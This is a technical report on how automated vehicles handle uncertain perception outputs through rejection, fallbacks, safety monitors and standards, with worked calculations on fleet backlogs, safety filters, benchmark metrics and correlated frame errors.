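In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends a request for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds of work, eight assistants can handle 960 an hour, nearly twice as many. If the traffic lights then fail and each moving car sends three requests an hour, the total rises at first to 3,000 an hour and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 320 cars are still moving, since they send 960 requests an hour. The other 680 cars are standing in the road, with an average wait of more than 40 minutes.

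On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights in a large part of the city. Videos in press reports showed driverless Waymo taxis standing at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. In a blog post a few days later, the company said that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

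By this account, many cars were stuck waiting for permission to do something they could already do. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. A rejection rate measured on ordinary days would have been a poor guide to this day, because the whole fleet met the same unusual condition at once. Rejections depend on each other across a fleet, as they do across consecutive frames, and an average rate doesn't reflect either kind of dependence.

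A takeover request to a driver in the car doesn't have to wait in a queue, but the driver may be reading or looking at a phone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to almost 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. At 130 km/h, a car travels 360 metres in ten seconds, during which it has to keep driving with the same perception system that has just rejected an output. A takeover request can work for roadworks that the car knows about a kilometre in advance, but not for an unclear object 40 metres ahead.

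Drivers who respond quickly may still respond wrongly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI-controlled machines, notes that human intervention gives little protection when people lack the information, time or authority to act effectively. The operator in the Tempe car, whose job was to take over in such a case, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

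### Stopping, and starting again

The most disruptive fallback is the minimal risk condition, which regulations for automated vehicles require in various forms. Braking at 2.5 m/s², a car needs 5.6 seconds and 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and more than 14 seconds and 260 metres from 130 km/h. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer, and the car has to change lanes using a perception system that may no longer be reliable. If it stops in its lane instead, other vehicles can run into it, and it can block an ambulance.

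*AutoAgent0* tested a verifier that scores each planned path for safety and progress, and rejects paths below a threshold. Varying the threshold on 34 simulated routes showed how too much caution can leave the vehicle standing still. The table shows four of the six thresholds, with collision counts calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
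|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated the last two collisions and caused ten more timeouts. With so few routes, a difference of one or two collisions could be due to chance, but the increase in timeouts is clear. Someone who counted only collisions would choose the strictest setting, even though more than a third of the routes ended without success under it.

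Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, where they simulated a car crossing junctions without traffic lights. A learned driving policy proposed steering and acceleration, and a safety filter changed any proposal that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. With a fixed safety margin, the car crossed successfully in only about 9% of runs and got stuck in 82% to 88%, an outcome they call a "conservative deadlock".

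The proposed system adjusts the margin. Five networks estimate how badly each action could turn out, and the system computes its uncertainty from both the spread within each estimate and the differences between the five. The filter allows smaller margins when this uncertainty is low and requires larger ones when it is unusually high. With this adjustment, the car crossed successfully in 86% to 92% of the runs and got stuck in 3% to 6%.

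The fixed margins added surprisingly little safety. In normal traffic, 4.6% and 8.7% of runs with the two fixed-margin filters ended in a collision or another serious violation, compared with 4.5% and 5.8% for the corresponding adjustable versions. In dense traffic the fixed margins did better, at 3.4% and 7.6% compared with 7.9% and 8.8%. Fixed margins might not cause deadlock in every car, because here the filter was also active while the policy was learning. The car hardly moved, so the policy got little experience of crossing junctions. A policy trained without the filter might have coped better with it.

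Li, Yu and colleagues also tested a design much closer to an ordinary rejection threshold, in which a backup policy takes over whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed value. The car got stuck in 42% of runs in normal traffic and 47% in dense traffic, because the backup policy is designed only to reduce risk, not to finish the crossing. It also had serious violations in 15% and 16% of runs, respectively, so the threshold stopped the car too often without making it safe.

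A stopped car therefore needs a way to start again, but moving brings back some of the danger that stopping removed. *AutoAgent0* lets the vision-language model choose among manoeuvres such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle, and the verifier checks the resulting path before the car moves. Compared with braking alone, this raised the success rate on the 200 routes from 74.0% to 83.4%, but it also raised collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. That is still far below the 0.445 collisions per route without any supervision, though most of the remaining collisions would not have happened if the car had stayed stopped.

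## What standards and regulations ask for

A manufacturer that builds rejection into a car usually has to convince an independent assessor and, in much of the world, an approval authority that the car is safe. None of the main standards and laws they apply requires a perception system to reject doubtful outputs, and none sets a rejection rate or a limit on selective risk. Most require something that rejection could help achieve, such as an acceptably low risk or a safe response to fog.

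How binding a provision is depends on the type of document. Laws bind everyone they cover, while standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A company that claims conformity with a standard has to meet only its normative clauses, which use the word "shall". Informative annexes contain explanations and examples. The table covers documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the US standards organisation UL, the United Nations, the EU and its aviation safety agency, EASA.

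| Document | Edition and status in late 2026 | Provision closest to rejection | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Part 4, clause 6: detect faults and reach a safe state | Requirement in a voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Clause 8: restrict the function or hand over control | Option within a required process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; revision planned | Clauses 9.5.2, 9.5.5 and 14.6.2; Annex G | Mostly guidance; the annex is informative |
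| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, 2025 | Annex B: ISO/PAS 8800 applied to automated driving | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First edition, 2024 | Supervisory safety architectures | Technical report without requirements |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case that covers perception failures | Requirement in a voluntary standard |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021, later amended | Paragraph 7.1: respond when conditions shorten the sensors' range | Binding where countries apply it |
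| UN Regulation 185 | Voted through in June 2026, not yet in force | Safe fallback | Binding once in force, where countries apply it |
| EU AI Act | Regulation 2024/1689 | Article 15: backup or fail-safe plans | Binding, but not directly on cars |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024 | Monitor inputs and indicate confidence | Guidance |

### Faults and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could control it. These grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 4 requires safety mechanisms that detect faults and bring the vehicle to a safe state before harm occurs. Part 5 sets out numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one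 dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D.

A camera that stops sending images fits this scheme well, but a network that reads a dirty "30" sign as "80" does not, because every chip and line of code may be working as designed. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) nevertheless claims that a run-time monitor can act as a "verifiable safety mechanism" under ISO 26262. The claim is reasonable for the monitor's software, which engineers can specify and test like any other. It doesn't establish how many of the network's errors the monitor catches.

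ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers the case of the dirty sign. It requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (clause 6), look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them (clause 7), and change the design where the risk is too high (clause 8). Rejection belongs to this last step, where a designer can also improve the sensors or the algorithm, restrict the function in some conditions, or hand control to the driver. A perception system could conform without ever rejecting an output if its errors were rare enough. Frequent rejection could prevent a system from conforming, because it can cause needless hard braking, which is also hazardous behaviour.

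The manufacturer chooses and justifies the acceptance criteria, typically for the whole vehicle. "No more injuries per kilometre than careful human drivers cause" is a usable criterion for a car, but an engineer can't use it directly to set the threshold of a pedestrian classifier. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this gap in the whole family of standards. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification for AI, assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the vehicle's criterion into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, this has not happened for Level 3 systems.

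### The specification for AI in road vehicles

When Scholz and colleagues tested rejection on German traffic signs in 2022, they wrote that no suitable standard existed. ISO 21448 had only just come out. The main addition since then is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full International Standard.

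The specification's introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The specification instead helps developers build a safety argument for each project. Several headings in the main text concern rejection. Clause 9.5.2 covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", 9.5.5 covers metrics and threshold design, and 14.6.2 covers technical safety measures during operation. These clauses probably contain mostly guidance, because the general requirements have their own subclauses (9.3 and 14.3).

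Annex G covers architectural and development measures. The published contents list gives only its title, but ISO's draft of August 2024 lists its entries, which include out-of-distribution data (G.3.2), confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification (G.4.4), monitoring several scores (G.4.6) and monitoring a changing environment (G.5.1). The annex is informative, so a developer can cite it as support for using such a monitor but doesn't have to use one.

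The specification also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism. A learned monitor therefore needs its own safety requirements, suitable data and test evidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of an AI component that detects whether a vehicle is inside its permitted area, one of the limits of its ODD. The paper derives the component's requirements from those that a SOTIF analysis set for the whole system.

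ISO plans to replace this first edition, which its catalogue marks for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered Part 2 of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), as a project for a full International Standard. Part 2 will contain general requirements, and later parts can add detail for methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report on automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. Neither project gives manufacturers anything to conform to yet.

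Other voluntary documents add little on rejection itself. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report for all industries. It can be used to design supervisory architectures, in which one component checks or limits another, but as a technical report it can't require them.

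UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists many topics that the case must address, including failures of perception and machine learning. The manufacturer can argue that rejection, or another measure, deals with some of these failures. The standard sets no pass mark for either argument.

### A worked example with stop signs

The British standards body BSI published an illustrative example of how a developer might apply ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a stop sign detector from its safety requirements to its tests. It covers only some of the specification's requirements.

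The system has three stages. The first prepares the camera image, for example by correcting the light level and removing noise. The second draws boxes around possible signs, and the third labels each box. In the first stage, before the network analyses anything, the system might reject an image that is too dark or noisy, or that shows signs of a damaged camera. A rejection could then trigger a safe state mechanism elsewhere in the vehicle. Hawkins writes "might" and "could", so rejection is optional even in this example.

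The requirements for the detector come from the vehicle's needs. A safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames it needs to recognise one, and how far it needs to stop comfortably from its top speed on a bad road. This leads to three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
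- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles, so readers can't check whether 95% follows from it. The chance of missing a whole sign also depends on how strongly errors in consecutive frames are correlated. The second requirement presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but as worded it would allow false detections in 99% of them.

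The example leaves unclear whether rejected frames count toward the 95%. The figure applies to frames "where a stop sign exists", which seems to include frames that the first stage rejects, but the requirement is addressed to the machine-learning component, which never receives those frames. If they don't count, a system could meet the requirement by rejecting every difficult image, even if it then missed the sign. Counting them would make each rejected frame with a stop sign a miss, which gives the designer a reason to reject as few as possible. A usable requirement would have to specify whether rejected frames count and limit how many in a row the system may reject.

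Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises how precision changes with recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. A car runs at one threshold, so a detector that scores 0.90 could meet the 95% requirement at a low threshold and fail it at a high one. Hawkins acknowledges that the developer has to justify the link between the 0.90 score and the three requirements, but the example doesn't include that justification.

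The detector must also score at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and partial cover. People who did not develop the model assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. In a test with artificial haze, the chosen model scored at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its input space and to report this to the team responsible for the larger system. Hawkins suggests that the teams might then agree to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would need to recognise when the fog exceeded that level, so the requirement could lead to a monitor. However, the example does not include haze among its reasons for rejecting an image, and a limit chosen with artificial haze would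 still have to match something the car can measure in real fog.

### Binding rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 157 contains the clearest legal requirement for something like rejection. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. Paragraph 7.1 requires a strategy for detecting and compensating for conditions that reduce the sensors' range. Examples include preventing activation, returning control to the driver and slowing down in poor visibility. This amounts to a mandatory ODD monitor with a fallback. The regulation doesn't require the system to recognise a wrong label in clear weather.

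Under Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. This normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the request, but it can start sooner after a severe failure. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among the many up for amendment in June 2026.

At the same session, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, voted for broader rules on automated driving that also cover driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June. The rules come in two texts. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each of these countries must adopt it into national law before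 it takes effect there.

Regulation 185 was not yet law in late 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) had expected the new rules to enter into force earlier, about a month after its report.

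The new rules set broad duties. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft global regulation as requiring a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, including weather, lighting and other road users. UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A perception system without a reject option could meet these requirements if its other safeguards were good enough.

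The authorities will rely mainly on the manufacturer's evidence. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, a co-chair explains that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This gives manufacturers room to use rejection, but it could also lead two authorities to judge the same monitor differently. A guidance document could reduce such differences, but negotiators were still revising it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Workshops on applying the new rules began on 15 October.

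The EU AI Act affects cars mostly indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in vehicles from most of the Act, because the EU already has separate laws on vehicle approval. Articles 107 and 109 amend those laws so that the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules. One of these requirements, in Article 15, is robustness, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Until the Commission writes this requirement into vehicle law, Article 15 does not oblige carmakers to provide such a plan.

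### Aviation asks for monitoring more directly

EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist humans or work in a team with them. It has no legal force, but it is more specific about monitors than the automotive documents. Under its objectives for companies that apply for approval, the system should check whether its inputs lie within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and indicate how confident it is in its outputs. If the other evidence leaves too much risk, the paper proposes an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the machine-learning component and hands over to a conventional backup. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI.

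In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, who cite the concept paper, the ODD monitor caught detector errors barely more often than random rejection would. This suggests that an input check alone might achieve little. An applicant could therefore meet the first objective with a monitor that hardly reduces selective risk, but could not use that monitor to excuse a detector that makes too many errors inside the ODD.

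### How much credit a safety case can give a monitor

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", into smaller claims that evidence can support. A monitor strengthens the case when including it justifies a claim of lower risk.

Suppose perception makes dangerous errors at a rate $\lambda$. The monitor rejects a share $m$ of them in time, and the fallback then prevents the danger in a share $s$ of those cases. False rejections occur at a rate $q$, and each has a probability $h$ of creating an equally dangerous situation. The rate of dangerous situations with the monitor is

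$$\lambda(1 - ms) + qh$$

If $\lambda$ is one per 1,000 hours and both $m$ and $s$ are 90%, the first part falls to 0.19 per 1,000 hours. If the monitor also causes two false rejections an hour, and one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, the second part adds 0.20. The monitor then reduces the total from 1 to 0.39, and about half of what remains comes from false rejections. This is about a 2.6-fold improvement, not the tenfold improvement one would expect from considering only the 90% of errors caught.

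The safety case therefore needs combined evidence for the monitor, the fallback and the harm from false alarms. The value of $m$ has to be estimated from dangerous errors, including those that occur under triggering conditions, and an AUROC doesn't provide it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* moves in this direction by weighing a monitor's safety gain against the resulting loss of availability, and by counting interventions as necessary only when they respond to hazardous perception errors.

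For faults, ISO 26262 (Part 9, clause 5) lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two elements if these are sufficiently independent. In one permitted division of an ASIL D requirement, one element is a monitor that carries the full ASIL D, and the component it checks needs no ASIL for that requirement. This looks attractive for a neural network that nobody can verify completely, but engineers must then show that the monitor meets ASIL D.

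Simple rules about speed or position are easier to develop to ASIL D, but the runway test suggests they may catch few of the network's errors. A learned monitor may catch more, but if it reuses the network's features, the two are not independent enough for this division. The safety case can still give such a monitor some credit based on its measured performance, but it should not multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

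A monitor can also test the safety case after the car is on the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes safety performance indicators, measurements that engineers attach to individual claims to check whether their assumptions still hold. In the paper's example, engineers need the probability that the car will miss a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but the car can't measure this without knowing who is there. Engineers might instead use substitutes such as ensemble disagreement, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

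The rejection rate could serve as another indicator. If the safety case assumes one rejection every 100 kilometres and the fleet records five, that assumption is wrong even if no vehicle has crashed. A stable rate is weaker evidence, because it would stay the same if the network began making confident errors that the monitor accepts.

Turning an alarm into a revised estimate of risk is harder. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, but not how likely a failure now is. It may also be unclear which conditions the car is in, for example whether light drizzle counts as rain. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also addresses the need to update confidence during operation. A yes-or-no alarm is enough to make a car slow down, but to change the numbers in its safety case,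 engineers also need to know how often the perception system is wrong when the alarm sounds and how often when it is silent.

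## What benchmark rejection rates say about a vehicle on the road

Researchers usually summarize a monitor's performance on a fixed set of labelled images with one or two numbers. These numbers help developers choose between scores, but a claim about a vehicle also requires information the images don't contain, such as how often danger occurs and how errors cluster.

### One curve and the numbers taken from it

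A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every threshold. To draw one, researchers sort the test images from most to least trusted output, accept them one by one, and record the share of errors among the outputs accepted so far. *ShiftGuard*, whose network mislabelled 708 of 10,000 small photographs, gives several points on this curve for each score it tested. The table compares the entropy of the softmax output with a combined score, which adds the highest softmax output and the distance from typical images of the predicted category.

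| Coverage | Entropy: errors accepted | Entropy: selective risk | Combined score: errors accepted | Combined score: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 34 | 0.68% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 111 | 1.59% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 171 | 2.14% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 286 | 3.18% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 708 | 7.08% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.86% for entropy and 1.36% for the combined score. Rejecting images at random would give 7.08%, and a perfect ranking, with all 708 errors below the correct outputs, would give about 0.26%. The AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a correct output above a wrong one, was 0.923 for entropy and 0.881 for the combined score.

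A third common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of correct outputs rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of the errors. *ShiftGuard* doesn't report this rate, but the table allows a good estimate. At 70% coverage, entropy rejects 665 of the 708 errors (94%) and 2,335 of the 9,292 correct labels (25%). Catching 95% of the errors would therefore mean rejecting between 25% and 30% of the correct labels, even though the AUROC is 0.923.

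### Thresholds, accuracy and severity

AURC gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels at which no car could operate. Most of entropy's clear advantage over the combined score on this measure comes from thresholds that reject a fifth or more of all images. At 90% coverage, the two scores differ by only five errors, so a manufacturer that can tolerate rejecting one output in ten would have almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

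AURC also depends on the network's accuracy. A network that is right 99.5% of the time and rejects images at random has an AURC of 0.5%, which is better than both scores in the table even though its rejections are useless. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* therefore subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking would achieve with the same network. The difference, called excess AURC, is about 0.6% for entropy in *ShiftGuard*. This makes scores on different networks easier to compare, but a vehicle's passengers benefit from high accuracy as much as from good rejection.

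None of these measures weights errors by severity. Suppose a sign classifier makes 1,000 errors, and in 50 of them it reads a speed limit of 30 as 80. A threshold that catches 95% of all errors misses 50, which could be the 50 misread speed limits. Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend first listing the specific faults that matter to the vehicle, such as a car mistaken for a pedestrian or a heading that is wrong by less than 5 degrees. Engineers then measure what share of each kind of fault the monitor detects at its actual threshold. ISO 26262 calls this share diagnostic coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage in the table above.

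Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a set of seven measures for evaluating monitors for neural networks, including those in cars. One is the coverage at which a monitor brings the error rate back to its original level after unfamiliar images are mixed into the test set. A designer can see directly from this measure how much the system would have to reject.

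Henriksson and colleagues tested a softmax threshold on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar photographs. The AUROC was 0.857, but the selective risk stayed above zero even as coverage approached zero, so some of the labels with the highest confidence counted as errors. This may be partly an artefact of the test, because they counted every label on an unfamiliar photograph as wrong, even though some of those photographs showed animals and vehicles from categories the network had learned.

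### Alarms when danger is rare

Half of the images in that test were unfamiliar, a far larger share than a car is likely to meet on the road. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning acting on the perception output would create a hazard. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, which is better than most of the results described so far. The table shows the outcome for a million frames.

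| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frame | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless frame | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless frames, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. At ten frames a second, a car would get about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 500 times lower.

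AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't reveal this problem because they don't depend on how common dangerous frames are. Henriksson and colleagues recommend also reporting precision, the share of alarms that are right, when one kind of image is much rarer than the other. Measured precision applies to the road only if the test set has the same proportion of dangerous frames as the road. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, researchers would need to label a million frames to get 100 dangerous ones.

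The monitor is still informative. When it raises no alarm, the chance of danger falls from one in 10,000 to one in 190,000.

### Whether one benchmark predicts another

Benchmarks might still show which score is best if the same score won on other data. Adding distance made the ranking worse in *ShiftGuard*, but *A Canary in the Neural Mine* found that a different kind of distance helped. Its method removes the directions in which the network's features vary most, because the softmax output already reflects most of that information. It then measures how far an image is, in the remaining directions, from the 100th-nearest correctly labelled training image of the predicted category. It combines this distance with the softmax score, using a weight tuned on held-out images.

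The combination did at least as well as softmax, measured by excess AURC, in 382 of 385 tests covering five networks and many kinds of altered or unusual photographs. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because distance alone did worse than softmax in both, and *ShiftGuard* tried only a simple distance, with one network and one dataset. The improvements were also often small. AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network, with the larger gain in the version where softmax had done worse.

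A method can also improve one measure while worsening another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network in two ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Training with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another, made the network slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence less useful for finding errors on familiar images. They note that in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, no method was best on every measure.

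They propose judging both tasks together, with one threshold for unfamiliar images and another for doubtful labels. In their experiments, the additional score for unfamiliar images helped considerably when those images were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. One of their new measures is the best result over all pairs of thresholds on the test data, so it can never be worse than the best result with a single threshold. This is not evidence that two thresholds work better on a road, where engineers must choose them in advance.

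*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which uncertainty score ranks best, even when the predictions stay the same. It compared three scores on 14 combinations of dataset and vision-language model. Entropy performed best in 11 of the 14 by the area under the curve between 50% and 100% coverage, but in only 7 by the error rate at 95% coverage. On a measure of how well the accepted outputs' probabilities matched actual outcomes, entropy performed best in none and the margin score in 10. These models were not driving systems, but a carmaker would also have to choose a measure.

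Henne, Gansloser and colleagues report an older comparison in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. Monte Carlo dropout improved on softmax for small everyday photographs but was the worst method on German traffic signs. With a larger network, it performed almost the same as softmax. Ensembles of separately trained networks were consistently the best. In a second comparison, every method, including ensembles, accepted a significant share of the unfamiliar images unless it also rejected many correct labels.

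Ensembles are therefore a reasonable first choice for a developer with enough computing power to run them. The ranking of scores that need less computation changes so often that developers should compare them on their own network and data, at a threshold the vehicle could actually use.

### From frames to encounters

Benchmarks usually count images, but a car approaching a stop sign sees it in many consecutive frames and has to recognise it once, early enough to stop. Hawkins's worked example for the British standards body requires detection in 95% of frames. Suppose each sign appears in 20 frames. A detector that misses one frame of every sign meets this requirement and still recognises every sign. A detector that catches 19 out of 20 signs in all their frames and misses the other sign completely also meets it, but a car using that detector would drive past one stop sign in 20.

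Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses an aircraft example to get from detection in single frames to detection over a whole encounter with a sign. The system looks for "no entry" signs through a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew when it detects one. The maximum speed is 30 knots, detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign, and the pilots need 3 seconds to react before they brake. This leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection, during which the network analyses 12 images. The system confirms the detection if the network finds the sign in at least six of them.

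The required accuracy comes from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it. Here the event is a malfunction of the warning, which would have minor consequences because the pilots are also looking for signs. The assessment therefore allows one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours. The possible causes include hardware faults, a malfunction of the cockpit warning system and a missed sign, and each gets part of this allowance. Pai takes these allowances from an earlier study, which allowed missed signs a probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight involves two such signs, so the system may miss each with a probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or one in 5,000.

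If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the system fails to confirm it when there are seven or more misses:

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This probability reaches the limit of one in 5,000 when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 10%, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. If the system needed only five detections, the network could miss up to 17.7% of the images, but the system would also confirm more signs that don't exist. Pai leaves false detections out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

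Rejection makes the per-image requirement harder to meet, because a rejected image can't help to confirm a sign and so has the same effect as a miss. Suppose the network meets the 10% limit exactly and a monitor then falsely rejects 5% of its correct detections. The share of images without a usable detection rises to 14.5%, and the system misses about one sign in 1,800, almost three times the allowed rate. A designer could avoid this by requiring fewer detections when the monitor has rejected some images, but would then have to check the effect on false warnings.

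The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that misses are independent. Under it, making the limit 2,000 times stricter, at one missed sign in ten million, would only require lowering the miss rate per image from 12.4% to just under 4%. That reduction seems far too small, because 12 images of the same sign taken within about a second are likely to be missed together.

Suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and that it misses enough images of the other signs to bring its average miss rate to 10%. The network still meets the requirement, but the system misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. If the network instead missed every image of one sign in ten and no others, the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. A network that misses exactly six of the 12 images of every sign falls far short of the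 requirement, yet the system never misses a sign.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume they are when setting the requirements, though not when testing whether the system meets them. Pai is right about the tests, which have to use real image sequences and count missed signs. But this means the 10% requirement is little more than a starting point for development, since meeting it does not show that the system is safe enough.

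The target would also be much stricter in a driverless car, because nobody else would notice a stop sign that the car missed. The aircraft system assists pilots, who should see the sign anyway.

### What a monitor adds to the network

A monitor that catches a share $m$ of the network's dangerous errors reduces the rate of accepted dangerous errors by a factor of $1/(1-m)$. The softmax threshold that Scholz and colleagues tested on traffic signs caught 76% of the errors, which reduced the rate of accepted errors by a factor of about 4. Reducing it by a factor of 20 requires catching 95%, and a factor of 1,000 requires 99.9%.

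The scores in *ShiftGuard* fell far short of catching 99.9% of errors. Rejecting the half of images with the highest entropy still let through 8 of the 708 errors, a reduction by a factor of about 90. If a network must become a thousand times safer before a manufacturer can use it, a monitor of this kind can provide only part of that improvement at any tolerable rejection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches 99.9% of errors, engineers would also need to test it on about 3,000 independent errors without a miss.

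Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that redundancy reduces failure rates only if the failures are independent. Weather alone can make a network and its monitor fail at the same time.

Suppose a car drives in clear weather 95% of the time and in fog 5% of the time.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average over driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 0.5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Monitor misses an error | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
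| Wrong output accepted | 0.01% | 8% | 0.41% |

The planner receives an undetected error in 0.41% of frames, about seven times the 0.06% obtained by multiplying the first two averages. The rate is higher because most errors occur in fog, where the monitor also performs worst. As a result, the monitor catches only about 72% of the network's errors, rather than the 96% it appears to catch. This happens even if the network and the monitor fail independently within each kind of weather.

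### Estimating performance by situation

*CUBICS* avoids this averaging over different conditions by dividing the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimating a component's failure rate separately for each. It then weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs. In one experiment, it ran YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on 10,000 driving images from BDD100K and counted how many of the labelled people the detector found.

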